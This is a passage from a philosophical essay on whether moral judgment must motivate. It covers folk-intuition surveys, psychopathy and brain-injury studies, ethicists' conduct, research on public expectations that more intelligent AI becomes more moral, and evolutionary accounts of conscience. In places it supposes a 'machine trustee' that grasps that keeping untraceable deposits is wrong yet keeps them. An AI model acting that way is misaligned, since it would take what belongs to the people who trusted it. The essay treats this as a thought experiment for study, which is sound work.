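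That requirement would handle the coconut, but it weakens the case for keeping promises. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses for games in which one player moves first. If they helped each other, both would save their harvests. Before the first harvest, the farmer whose corn is ripe benefits from being trustworthy, because his neighbour won't help him otherwise. Once his corn is in, he would be better off losing his trustworthiness for a day, unless he needs another agreement at that moment. Parfit makes the same point about promises that one could break quickly and in secret.

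Gauthier also argued that people who accept his theory of rationality do better than people who don't. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful but false. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards beliefs about rationality, so Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is named Bertie and has a pink bow tie. People would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

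These objections concern what it is rational to do, but selection doesn't depend on whether an act is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Danielson asks instead how to design agents that would play the game well against a variety of opponents. His agents are computer programs that can read each other. A conditional strategy is then a fixed procedure that determines how a program plays, and the program never reconsiders it. If such programs earn more, a designer will keep more of them, whether or not each act of cooperation was rational for the program that performed it.

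A trustee who can reconsider may have a reason to return the deposit. If his disposition is merely a habit he can't break, Parfit seems right that returning it serves none of his aims. But if he became honest by coming to care about honesty, his *S* has a new element. By Williams's standard, he then has a reason to return the deposit for as long as he cares, even if keeping it would bring him more apprentices. The original spreader would see this as a drawback. He wants a conscience only while the owner is choosing a trustee, so he would make it temporary if he could do so without anyone noticing.

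## What surveys show about who counts as making a moral judgment

Suppose the spreader, the trustee who wants only to pass on his habits, admits in private that he ought to return an untraceable deposit but feels no inclination to do it. Internalists say he doesn't really think he ought to return it, and externalists say he does. Both expect ordinary speakers to agree with them, so it makes sense to ask people.

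### How philosophers divide

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 41.0% of the 1,429 who answered the question on moral motivation accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 39.3% externalism. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so this small gap is weak evidence that internalism is the more common view.

Specialists are just as split. Dung reports that 41.2% of metaethicists, who study what morality is and whether moral claims can be true, favoured internalism and 44.8% favoured externalism. Those percentages are consistent with 91 and 99 people, so the order would have reversed if five externalists had switched to internalism. Metaethicists agree much more about moral realism, which 65.4% favoured, against 25.9% for anti-realism. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism, the combination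 that Häggström's "Tall Order" requires. The real share is probably lower, since realists tend towards externalism.

Opinion has also shifted towards externalism. Internalists led externalists by 35% to 30% in the departments surveyed in 2009, but externalists led by 33% to 30% in comparable departments in 2020.

Philosophers' verdicts on amoralists may depend on theories they already hold. A noncognitivist, who thinks a moral judgment is something like a desire, can hardly accept that someone without the desire has made the judgment. A realist who thinks it is an ordinary belief has less reason to insist on a motive. People who have never heard of the dispute don't have these commitments, which is a good reason to survey them.

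### Could Anna think she ought to give?

Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, gave six short stories to 176 people, nearly all of them students. In the basic story, Anna watches a television programme about starving people in Sudan and is not motivated at all to give them money. They asked whether it could be the case that Anna thinks she is morally required to give. Four other stories add a fact about Anna's mental health, and the last replaces her with a society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving.

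| Story | Share who said "yes, it could" |
|---|---|
| Anna, with nothing added | 76% |
| Anna is mentally healthy | 79% |
| Anna is deeply depressed | 79% |
| Anna is apathetic | 60% |
| Anna is a psychopath | 42% |
| A whole society | 72% |

Simple internalists should expect people to say no every time. Conditional internalists should expect them to say no about the healthy Anna and yes about the depressed one. Participants were equally willing to say yes about both.

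The psychopath was the exception, mainly because of participants who had never studied philosophy. They answered no by 58 to 31, while those who had studied philosophy for about half a semester answered yes by 42 to 40. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that the first group thought a person without empathy can't make moral judgments, which is different from thinking that moral judgments must motivate the person who makes them. This is plausible, since most of this group said yes about the healthy, apathetic and depressed Annas, who were just as unmotivated.

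In the story about a whole society, the citizens might still have been moved by their other moral judgments. Strandberg and Björklund therefore asked 101 more students about a society whose members sort actions into right, wrong and required much as we do, but are never moved by any of these judgments. Of these students, 82 said that the citizens could actually think they were required to do the acts in question, despite having no moral motivation.

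### Does she believe it?

Two years later, Strandberg and Björklund joined three other philosophers to run new surveys, in which they asked what Anna *does* think rather than what "could" be the case. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015) began by repeating an older study. Shaun Nichols had told 26 students about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for money, says he knows that hurting others is wrong, and doesn't care. Of these students, 85% said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong. When Björnsson and colleagues gave the same text to 93 people online, only 48% said so, and a group of 40 American college students split evenly.

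They also thought Nichols's story was a poor test. John could still have a weak moral motive, and readers may credit him with understanding because they want to blame a murderer. So they replaced the murder in the story with a purchase. Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She classifies not taking the left phone as "morally wrong", but she hasn't the slightest desire to take it. Since the left phone costs her nothing extra, self-interest can't be outweighing a weak moral motive.

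Each participant answered one of three questions: whether Anna *understands*, *believes* or *herself thinks* that it is morally wrong not to choose the left phone. Björnsson and colleagues also varied the reason for her indifference. In a comparison version, she does feel a moral pull but gives in to her liking for a phone of another colour. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question about each version.

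| What participants read about Anna | "Understands" | "Believes" | "Herself thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels the pull but gives in | 85% | 80% | not asked |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| She calls acts wrong only because others do | 51% | 45% | 20% |
| No explanation | 55% | 36% | not asked |

People's answers depend heavily on the verb. When Anna lacked compassion and empathy, 76% said she understood that her choice was wrong, but only 46% said she believed it. These answers fit badly with philosophers' usual assumption that whoever knows something also believes it. Björnsson and colleagues guess that believing a moral claim involves endorsing it in a way that understanding doesn't. They rejected the idea that people ascribe understanding in order to blame, because 58% ascribed it to Anna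 when she shot a hiker and 62% when she shot a motorcycle. Many people may therefore be willing to say that the unmoved trustee understands that keeping the deposit is wrong, but reluctant to say he believes it.

People's answers also depended on why Anna was indifferent. They were most willing to ascribe belief to her when she had a motive that was outweighed, and least willing when she had none and they were given no explanation. Björnsson and colleagues think this suggests that people assume by default that moral judgments come with motives, but drop the assumption when something could be blocking the motive. They think certain forms of conditional internalism fit this pattern best. The groups were small, though, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

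Externalists can explain the same pattern. If nearly everyone who thinks an act is wrong feels some reluctance to do it, a complete and unexplained lack of reluctance is evidence that a person doesn't think the act is wrong. Similarly, we would doubt a man who said he was starving but ignored his dinner, even though a person can be hungry without wanting dinner. Björnsson and colleagues tried to prevent this inference by stating that Anna classifies acts as the rest of us do. But they put "morally wrong" in quotation marks throughout, which may have led some readers to suspect that she didn't mean it.

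### Reading the two studies together

Björnsson and colleagues conclude that their results count somewhat against externalism. Some participants said that the psychopathic Anna believes the act is wrong, but they discount these answers, mainly because just as many participants said the same of the Anna who merely repeats what others call wrong. This second Anna uses moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense, so nobody in the debate thinks she makes a moral judgment of her own. If people say that even she "believes" the act is wrong, their use of the word is little evidence that someone makes a moral judgment.

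That is a fair point about "believes". It is less convincing about "herself thinks", which participants did use to separate the two Annas. Only 20% said that the Anna who repeats others herself thinks the act wrong, but 49% said so of the psychopathic Anna. About half of this group, then, seems to have credited an entirely unmoved person with a moral view of her own. (In a Swedish sample of 77 people, the figure was 32%.)

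The biggest discrepancy is between the two papers. In the earlier one, 79% of participants said that a healthy, unmoved Anna could think she was required to give. In the later one, when the story didn't explain Anna's indifference, 36% said that she does believe her choice is wrong. Participants may have taken "could" to mean only that nothing they had read ruled out the belief. But internalists think that the story of the healthy Anna *does* rule it out, so internalist participants should have answered no even on that reading.

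The two results are compatible if people think that moral judgment without motivation is possible but unusual, as externalists do. But the surveys used different participants and different stories, so other explanations are possible. They do make it hard to maintain that ordinary speakers find the amoralist as absurd as a married bachelor.

### What a survey of usage can settle

The strongest defence of these surveys is that philosophers were already relying on claims about what people would say. Anyone who argues that "we" wouldn't call Patrick's indifferent agreement a moral judgment is predicting how people speak, and asking those people tests the prediction better than asking colleagues who share the same theory. Usage also matters to noncognitivists, many of whom hold that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. That account becomes less plausible if people readily ascribe moral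 judgments to those who have no such attitudes.

Still, a widely shared concept can be a poor guide to how minds work. Strandberg and Björklund found that 79% of respondents thought a depressed person could judge that she ought to give and feel no motivation to do so. Michael Cholbi has cited evidence that depression doesn't typically remove moral motivation. Strandberg and Björklund answer that they were asking what is conceivable, so Cholbi's evidence doesn't count against their result. They are right, but for the same reason their result isn't evidence about actual depressed people. According to a review of *Motivational Internalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jesse Prinz wants to treat internalism as a claim about psychology and to test it with evidence beyond intuitions. If he is right that internalism is a psychological claim, the evidence has to come from how people actually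 judge and act.

Surveys also do not help predict what an agent will do, since the machine trustee would keep the deposits no matter how many people agreed that it "believes" keeping them is wrong.

### Expecting morality from intelligence

The public's expectations about machines also matter because people act on them. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked whether laypeople expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence doesn't by itself guarantee greater morality. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British.

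In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. The description said that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants rated the intelligent man and machine as more moral than the unintelligent ones, but they may have taken "moral" to mean only "knows the rules". In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was wrong. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair.

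In one of these studies, 362 participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after a scientific breakthrough had greatly increased its intelligence. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.5 points for both Tom, a man, and OmegaAI, a machine. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. So participants expected a machine that got better at reaching goals of any kind to become more concerned about harm and fairness, and they expected a larger increase in the machine than in the man.

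Part of the effect may come from the low starting point, since a machine too simple to understand harm can hardly worry about causing it. In two pilot studies that began with an AI comparable to current models, participants still rated it as more moral after it became more intelligent. But those studies didn't separate motivation from competence.

These answers are compatible with the ones about Anna. Björnsson and colleagues told participants that she had no moral motive, and most still said that she understood. Myers and Everett said nothing about OmegaAI's motives, and participants seem to have assumed it had the ones they would expect in a person.

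In one study, 365 people rated how much the breakthrough would change the agent, and they expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness and a smaller increase in danger. Expecting a larger gain in competence brought no such benefit once Myers and Everett took motivation into account, so trust depended mostly on moral motivation, the quality for which participants had the least evidence.

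Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. The public's expectation may then be roughly accurate for the wrong reason. If people think that intelligence brings good motives, they may see less need to demand safety training, which would make their expectation less accurate.

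## Patients and professional ethicists: groups in which judgment and conduct can be compared

Anna and OmegaAI are fictional, so what people say about them can't show whether any real person judges an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Psychologists and neurologists have looked for such people among offenders with psychopathic traits and patients with damage to the front of the brain. Ethics professors know more about moral arguments than most people do, and researchers can check whether they also behave better.

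### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, callousness, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt. Clinicians usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, which they fill in from interviews and criminal records. Psychopaths look like real amoralists because they seem to know the rules but break them without remorse.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths know moral rules. He used a task that Elliot Turiel had developed for children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children can pass it by their fourth birthday. They think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only if there is a rule against it. Blair suspected that people, like many social animals, have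 a mechanism that stops them attacking a victim who shows distress. He thought that psychopaths lack this mechanism and so never learn what is special about harming someone.

Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all of whom had faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths drew no distinction between the two kinds of rule, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when they explained their answers. They treated breaches of etiquette like hitting people, saying that both would be wrong whatever anyone in authority allowed. Blair's explanation was that the psychopaths hoped for release and wanted to seem reformed.

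Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, removed the incentive to sound strict by telling 109 imprisoned offenders that half the transgressions on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, then asking them to pick out that half. The offenders' IQ predicted how well they did, but their total psychopathy scores didn't. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

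In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) thinks the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked offenders whether an act was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked them which acts normal people consider wrong. An anthropologist can answer that kind of question about a village without sharing any of its opinions. Knowing that exactly half the items belong in each group also makes them easier to sort. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the offenders were working out a pattern in how other people talk. Although total psychopathy didn't predict performance, offenders with more of the emotional deficits, such as callousness, did worse.

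Levy concludes that psychopaths know the rules about harm but don't believe them in the ordinary sense. This resembles Hare's reply that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, but Levy doesn't infer the lack of belief from a lack of motive. He predicts that psychopaths would deny that some of these rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anyone. Such denials would be good evidence that doesn't presuppose internalism, but the forced-choice results don't include any. They show that psychopaths can learn to classify acts as other people do, which the machine trustee could do too.

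Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions, all in the Netherlands, on seven impersonal and 14 personal moral dilemmas. In most of the dilemmas, harming one person would save several others. An impersonal dilemma might involve flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and a personal one might involve pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. All three groups said yes to impersonal harm more often than to personal harm. Cima and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the dilemmas or on a questionnaire with items such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend.

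With only 14 psychopaths, though, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The psychopaths were on average the group most willing to do the harm in eight of the eleven dilemmas where it would benefit other people, and in four of these they said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. The researchers also asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about choice rather than judgment. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both what they would do and what was acceptable. Psychopathic traits predicted the students' choices but not their judgments. This fits externalism, although the traits were measured by questionnaire and probably few of the students were psychopaths.

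### How large the difference is

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined the results of 23 such studies, with 4,376 participants, in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (2016). A positive correlation here means that more psychopathic people gave more atypical answers.

| Studies | Average correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas about sacrificing someone | 0.16 |
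| Questionnaires about moral reasoning | 0.10 |
| Published | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 0.03 |

The overall figure of 0.14 is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.22. If half of all participants answered atypically, a figure of 0.14 would mean that about 57% of the more psychopathic half did so, against 43% of the less psychopathic half. The averages for the reasoning questionnaires and for the unpublished studies are too close to zero to rule out chance.

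Even this small difference may not be a difference in knowledge. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical, but many utilitarians would call it correct. In a separate analysis of six studies, more psychopathic people gave less weight to harm when they judged whether something was wrong (a correlation of −0.26). Someone who gives little weight to harm may still understand that other people suffer but care less about it.

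Averages can also hide differences between kinds of psychopath. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a 2021 study of offenders, found that the total psychopathy score was unrelated to moral decisions, while its components were related to those decisions in opposite directions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment that directly addresses Levy's worry about learned phrases. The researchers asked some participants whether *they* found an act acceptable, and others whether *society* would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ slightly from others both in their grasp of society's standards and in their own standards.

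So psychopathic people's moral understanding seems to be slightly reduced at most, if these tests measure moral understanding. Marshall and colleagues quote an older description of psychopaths as people who "know the words, but not the music". That description fits the results but doesn't settle whether knowing the words amounts to moral judgment.

The evidence that psychopaths "don't care" is weaker than the title of the Dutch study suggests, because none of these tests measured moral motivation. Cima and colleagues inferred its absence mainly from the men's crimes and their flat emotional responses (a stressful task didn't raise their levels of the hormone cortisol). But psychopathic offenders are also often impulsive, and an impulsive man may feel some reluctance to steal and steal anyway. Simple internalism requires only that reluctance. Psychopaths would refute it if they made full moral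 judgments and had no moral motive at all, but the studies haven't established either condition.

### Patients who changed after a brain injury

Some patients are harder to dismiss, because nobody doubts that they once made moral judgments. Adults who suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, may keep their intelligence and memory but become irresponsible, unfeeling and bad at planning. Neurologists call this condition acquired sociopathy. The best-known patient, EVR, had a family and a good job before surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. Afterwards he went bankrupt, lost jobs and divorced twice, although his IQ was still very high. When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio interviewed him about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, he reasoned at least as well as most adults.

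Damasio and his colleagues also measured such patients' skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. In healthy people it rose when they looked at disturbing pictures, such as those of mutilated bodies. In patients with ventromedial damage it hardly rose, though it responded normally to simple stimuli such as a loud noise. One patient said he knew the pictures ought to disturb him, but they didn't.

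In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued from these cases that internalism is false:

1. The patients learned moral words normally before their injury, and they still use them correctly and reason well about what people ought to do. So they make moral judgments.
2. Their conduct, and the missing skin response, show that these judgments no longer motivate them.
3. So a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it.

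She called such patients "walking counterexamples". They suit her purpose better than psychopaths do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have said that psychopaths don't mean what other people mean by moral words. That is much harder to say about EVR, who presumably used those words with their usual meaning until his operation.

Michael Cholbi objected to Roskies's first step on the grounds that people's actions, as well as their words, are evidence of what they believe. If a man says the ice is too thin to walk on and then walks on it, we may doubt that he believes it, however fluently he explains the danger. Cholbi also suggested that the injury may make patients unreliable about their own beliefs, and Roskies replied that he had misread the research. But on Cholbi's main point, he and Roskies are in the same position as Brink and Hare.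 If conduct counts as evidence of moral belief only because moral beliefs motivate, Cholbi is relying on the view that Roskies wants to test.

Kennett and Fine's reply about these patients is more useful because it suggests a further experiment. They argue that the judgment that should motivate someone is "I ought to do this now", but the interviews asked patients what somebody in a story ought to do. EVR could explain why trustees must return deposits, but when he had a box of money in front of him, he might never have judged that *he* must return it. To test this, researchers would have to ask patients about their own obligations when they are about to act.

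The second step has problems too. A skin response is a sign of emotional arousal, but someone can be motivated without much feeling, like Lewis's voter, who reluctantly supported the better candidate. EVR might have had a "cold" desire to do right that he was too disorganised to act on. He also neglected his own interests and made ruinous decisions that had nothing to do with morality, so conditional internalists have independent grounds for saying that he wasn't practically rational.

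The judgment of patients with ventromedial damage is not entirely intact either. Cima and colleagues report that these patients answer most moral dilemmas as other people do, but are more willing to approve of harming someone directly when this would greatly benefit others. The 14 psychopaths, whose emotional deficits look similar in some ways, did not differ significantly from the comparison groups on those dilemmas.

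The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter. Damasio's group described two adults who had suffered it before they were 16 months old, and who behaved badly and reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children. If two cases are any guide, people may need normal emotional responses to acquire moral understanding but not to keep most of it. That would fit Railton's account of ethical learning, but it would mean that an agent could lose its moral motivation after it had learned, as EVR may have done.

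Depression, a more familiar case, supports the claim that moral judgment can remain when action stops, but it may not show a loss of moral motivation. A severely depressed woman who can't get out of bed to visit her sick mother may have lost her energy, or her belief that a visit would do any good, rather than her moral motivation. Depressed people often feel excessive guilt about what they have failed to do, which would be strange if they no longer cared. Depression is therefore a poor model for the trustee, who sleeps well and does everything else efficiently.

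### Ethics professors

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists (philosophy professors who specialise in ethics) with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. In one survey, they asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 non-philosophers in the United States about matters such as eating meat, giving to charity, voting and replying to students.

The groups differed most in their opinions about meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad to some degree, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the non-philosophers. But more than a third of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and this proportion did not differ significantly from the other groups'. Schwitzgebel calls this "cheeseburger ethics", after an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes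 to the cafeteria for a burger.

Ethicists also set stricter standards for charitable giving, but what they said they gave was less closely related to what they thought they should give than in the other groups. Schwitzgebel and Rust used eight years of official records to compare voting. Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, and political scientists voted more often than either. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) quotes Schwitzgebel as saying of the whole project that "never once have we found ethicists as a whole behaving better" than the comparison groups.

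The study of student emails is the best designed, because it compares professors' opinions and claims with what they did. About 83% of the ethicists, 83% of the other philosophers and 85% of the non-philosophers thought it morally bad not to reply consistently to student emails. Most claimed to answer at least 95% of them. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors three messages made to look like emails from students. Miller (2013), in *Ethicists' behavior not more moral, study finds*, reports that ethicists were no more likely than the others to respond, and no more likely to act on the values they professed. How often professors said they replied was at best weakly related to how often they did, and whether they thought it wrong not to reply didn't predict how often they replied.

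This last result casts some doubt on the rest of the research, which relies heavily on what professors say about themselves. If their claims about email are unreliable, their claims about what they eat and donate may be too. Ethicists with strict moral opinions also have a reason to exaggerate how well they behave, since they know that admitting otherwise would make them look hypocritical. But that exaggeration should make ethicists look better than they are, and they still didn't look better than other professors.

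Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues, ethicists again reported behaving no better than their colleagues. The exception was meat, where the German-speaking ethicists had stricter opinions and were more likely to be vegetarian. Moral argument may have changed their diets, but vegetarians may also be more likely to go into ethics, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

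Greater moral expertise was associated with stricter opinions on a few questions and, in one study, with a different diet, but not with more voting or more replies to students' emails. The email result can't show that knowledge fails to motivate, because ethicists' opinions about email were no stricter than anyone else's, and everybody already knew that they should reply. Meat and charity are more informative, because American ethicists judged these more strictly but showed little or no sign of better conduct.

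Treating ethicists as amoralists would be a mistake. A professor who eats beef while thinking it wrong may do so reluctantly, and simple internalism requires no more motivation than that. She may also be mistaken that eating beef is wrong, in which case she has a moral judgment but no moral knowledge. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* objects that a few questionnaire items are a narrow basis for judging anyone's character. The studies provide little evidence about whether ethicists would return a deposit that nobody could trace.

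Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong sees that decent colleagues eat it, and decides that she can be decent and eat it too. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain how ethicists' opinions could become stricter without their conduct becoming stricter too.

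### From exceptions to populations

Internalism makes a claim about every possible agent, so a single clear case of moral judgment without motivation would refute it. EVR comes closest, but his case isn't clear. A few striking patients are of limited use in judging whether moral motivation would disappear from a population, because that is a question about frequencies.

Selection requires heritable differences, and the effects of EVR's operation can't be inherited. Psychopathic traits are more relevant because twin studies suggest they are partly heritable, and they seem to leave most moral understanding intact. So humans probably do have the heritable variation that selection would need to remove moral motivation while keeping most moral knowledge.

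It is much less clear that people who know what is right but aren't moved by it do well. The patient EVR lost his money as well as his scruples, but his brain damage also impaired his judgment in general, so his bankruptcy doesn't show what would happen to someone who lost only his scruples. Samples from prisons and forensic hospitals are poor evidence because they contain offenders who were caught. They leave out, for example, a trustee who has kept every untraceable deposit for thirty years without being discovered, and who may now hold public office. Studies of students and the general public can include people like him, but the ones described here measured answers to dilemmas, not income or numbers of children or apprentices.

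Ethicists are useful to study because, unlike the patients, they have no impairment. They suggest that normal people can acquire much more moral knowledge, or at least more moral opinion, and behave much as before. Moorhouse and MacAskill feared something similar when they predicted that a society might learn the moral truth and carry on as before. If Schwitzgebel is right that people aim to be about as good as their neighbours, their conduct also depends on who those neighbours are. When trustees who keep deposits for themselves grow rich and take on more apprentices, the town's ordinary, fairly conscientious trustees can do less and still be about average.

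## Why moral judgment came to motivate humans, and whether it would go on doing so

Most people are at least somewhat motivated to do what they judge right, unlike the trustee who keeps deposits without a qualm. Whether that motivation would survive competition depends partly on why humans have it.

### Joyce's hypothesis

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce argues that the capacity to make moral judgments is innate, in the sense that genes for it helped our ancestors reproduce. Culture heavily influences what people judge to be wrong, but the readiness to see some acts as forbidden comes from natural selection. According to Singer's (2006) review, also called *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks moral judgments have "practical clout", a combination of authority and inescapability. A trustee who thinks it is merely unwise to keep a deposit for himself can stop worrying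 once he finds a safe way to do it, but one who thinks it is wrong will still object to it.

Joyce argues that moral judgment has clout because prudence often fails. Cooperation tends to benefit people in the long run, but the benefits are distant and the temptation to cheat is close. Suppose a trustee can gain 2 today by keeping a deposit, but the heirs will eventually trace it and he will lose 10 in the scandal nine years from now. If a loss *D* years away feels like its true size divided by 1 + *D*, this one feels like a loss of 1, so he keeps the deposit and ends up 8 worse off. Now suppose he also thinks that keeping it is wrong, and this thought weighs 3 with him. His reasons for returning it now total 4, against 2 for keeping it, so he returns it.

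The same conscience loses him 2 whenever a deposit is untraceable, because he returns that deposit too. If a fraction *t* of deposits are traceable, his conscience gains him an average of 8*t* − 2(1 − *t*), or 10*t* − 2, per deposit, which is positive if more than one deposit in five is traceable.

A weaker conscience would do better still. If the thought of wrongdoing weighed only 1.5, he would return the traceable deposits (2.5 against 2) and keep the others (1.5 against 2). So the failure of prudence explains a conscience just strong enough to back prudence up, but it is harder to see why that failure would produce a stronger one. Perhaps the reason is that trustees have to guess which deposits are traceable, and someone who may set a rule aside whenever it seems safe will be quick to decide that it is safe.

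According to Metapsychology's review of *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks it was useful to moralise many kinds of social arrangements, not that humans evolved to cooperate unconditionally. Following Hume, he suggests that people project their emotions onto the world, so a trustee who is averse to cheating experiences his aversion as a feature of the cheating itself.

### Objections from psychology and culture

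Joyce puts guilt at the centre of conscience. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, asks how guilt can motivate good conduct when people normally feel it after they have misbehaved. They might foresee the guilt and want to avoid it, but then a belief about guilt motivates them, rather than guilt itself. Stich says he doesn't think about future guilt even when he decides to return a lost wallet. His students told him that they rarely do either, except for those from religious families when they were thinking about sex. These surveys were informal, but they suggest that Joyce still needs to explain how guilt motivates good conduct.

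In a model that Stich developed with Chandra Sripada, one mental mechanism picks up the norms that people in the surrounding culture punish others for breaking. Another stores those norms and produces a motive to follow them for their own sake and to punish anyone who doesn't. Stich thinks this explains much of moral judgment's clout without any special role for guilt. The model also includes a second, more speculative route, in which people reach moral judgments by explicit reasoning, possibly without the emotions or the stored norms. These judgments would have no built-in clout. The professor who concludes from an argument that she should be vegetarian and then buys a cheeseburger may have reached her opinion by this route.

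If Stich and Sripada are right, people become motivated to follow whatever norms those around them enforce, whether or not the norms are true. If a town stopped punishing trustees for keeping deposits they should return, its children would grow up without acquiring the norm, even though their genes had not changed.

Stich also doubts that cooperation deserves the central place Joyce gives it, because norms about food, the dead and deference to superiors are just as widespread. Joyce relied partly on Turiel's finding that young children separate moral rules from conventions. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* collects later results that are hard to square with this finding. Indians treated matters of food, sex and clothing as moral that Americans treated as conventional, and in one study many people's judgments of whipping and even slavery depended on what the authorities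 allowed. Stich suspects that moral judgments as rich as those Joyce describes are a fairly recent, Western practice.

The same paper objects that Joyce's reasoning would also apply to prudence. Storing food for the winter requires people to resist temptation too, so selection should have given prudential "oughts" a similar force. This is a problem for Joyce, who wants to use evolution to cast doubt on moral beliefs in particular. It is less of a problem for the idea that felt authority strengthens resolve, since prudential and moral motivation might well have the same origin.

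Culture may have contributed much more than Joyce allows. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, far too fast for genetic change to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* also describes the view that selection never favoured moral judgment for its own sake, and that it is a by-product of general intelligence. Neither point excludes a genetic contribution to the motive, because genes could supply a capacity for moral judgment while culture supplies its content. But if moral judgment's clout is itself cultural, it could disappear as quickly as those attitudes changed.

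Evolutionary models of altruism can't settle which of these accounts is right, because the models explain helpful behaviour but little about the beliefs or motives behind it. It is also unclear whether the main use of moral judgment is self-control. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argue in *Mysteries of morality* that evolutionary theories have concentrated on conscience and neglected people's readiness to condemn others. If condemning others was useful in its own right, a trustee could keep making moral judgments long after they had stopped restraining him.

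### Suikkanen's three types

Joyce finds it natural to assume that judging an act right makes a person more likely to do it. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, asks which mental process makes this happen. He thinks the labels "internalism" and "externalism" each cover too many views to help much here, and that they describe how regularly judgment and motivation occur together without identifying the process responsible. He sorts the candidate processes into three types.

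| Type | How judgment and motivation are related | A trustee who judges that he ought to return a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The judgment consists at least partly of motivation | Wants to return it, because wanting to is part of the judgment |
| B | The judgment is a separate state that can cause motivation by itself | Comes to want to return it, if his mind is generally coherent |
| C | The judgment causes motivation only with the help of something else | Comes to want to return it if he also has, for example, a desire to do whatever he ought |

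Type A includes besires, which are supposed to be beliefs and desires at once, and the simple noncognitivist view that judging that one ought to return the deposit just is wanting to return it. Michael Smith's view is of type B. He thinks that judging that I ought to return the deposit is believing that fully rational people would want me to return it, and that it would be incoherent to believe this and not want to return it. The disposition Copp describes, to want whatever one believes is right, is of type C, because it links only moral judgments to the matching desires, whereas coherence applies to the whole mind.

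Suikkanen assumes that the ability to shape one's motives by making judgments is an adaptation. A person who is tired, thirsty, hungry and in danger can't deal with everything at once, and does better if she judges what she ought to do first and then wants to do it. In a hunt, different people have to find the animals, chase them and release the traps, and everyone wants the last job because it is easy. Hunters who can agree on what each ought to do, and are then moved to do it, will catch more.

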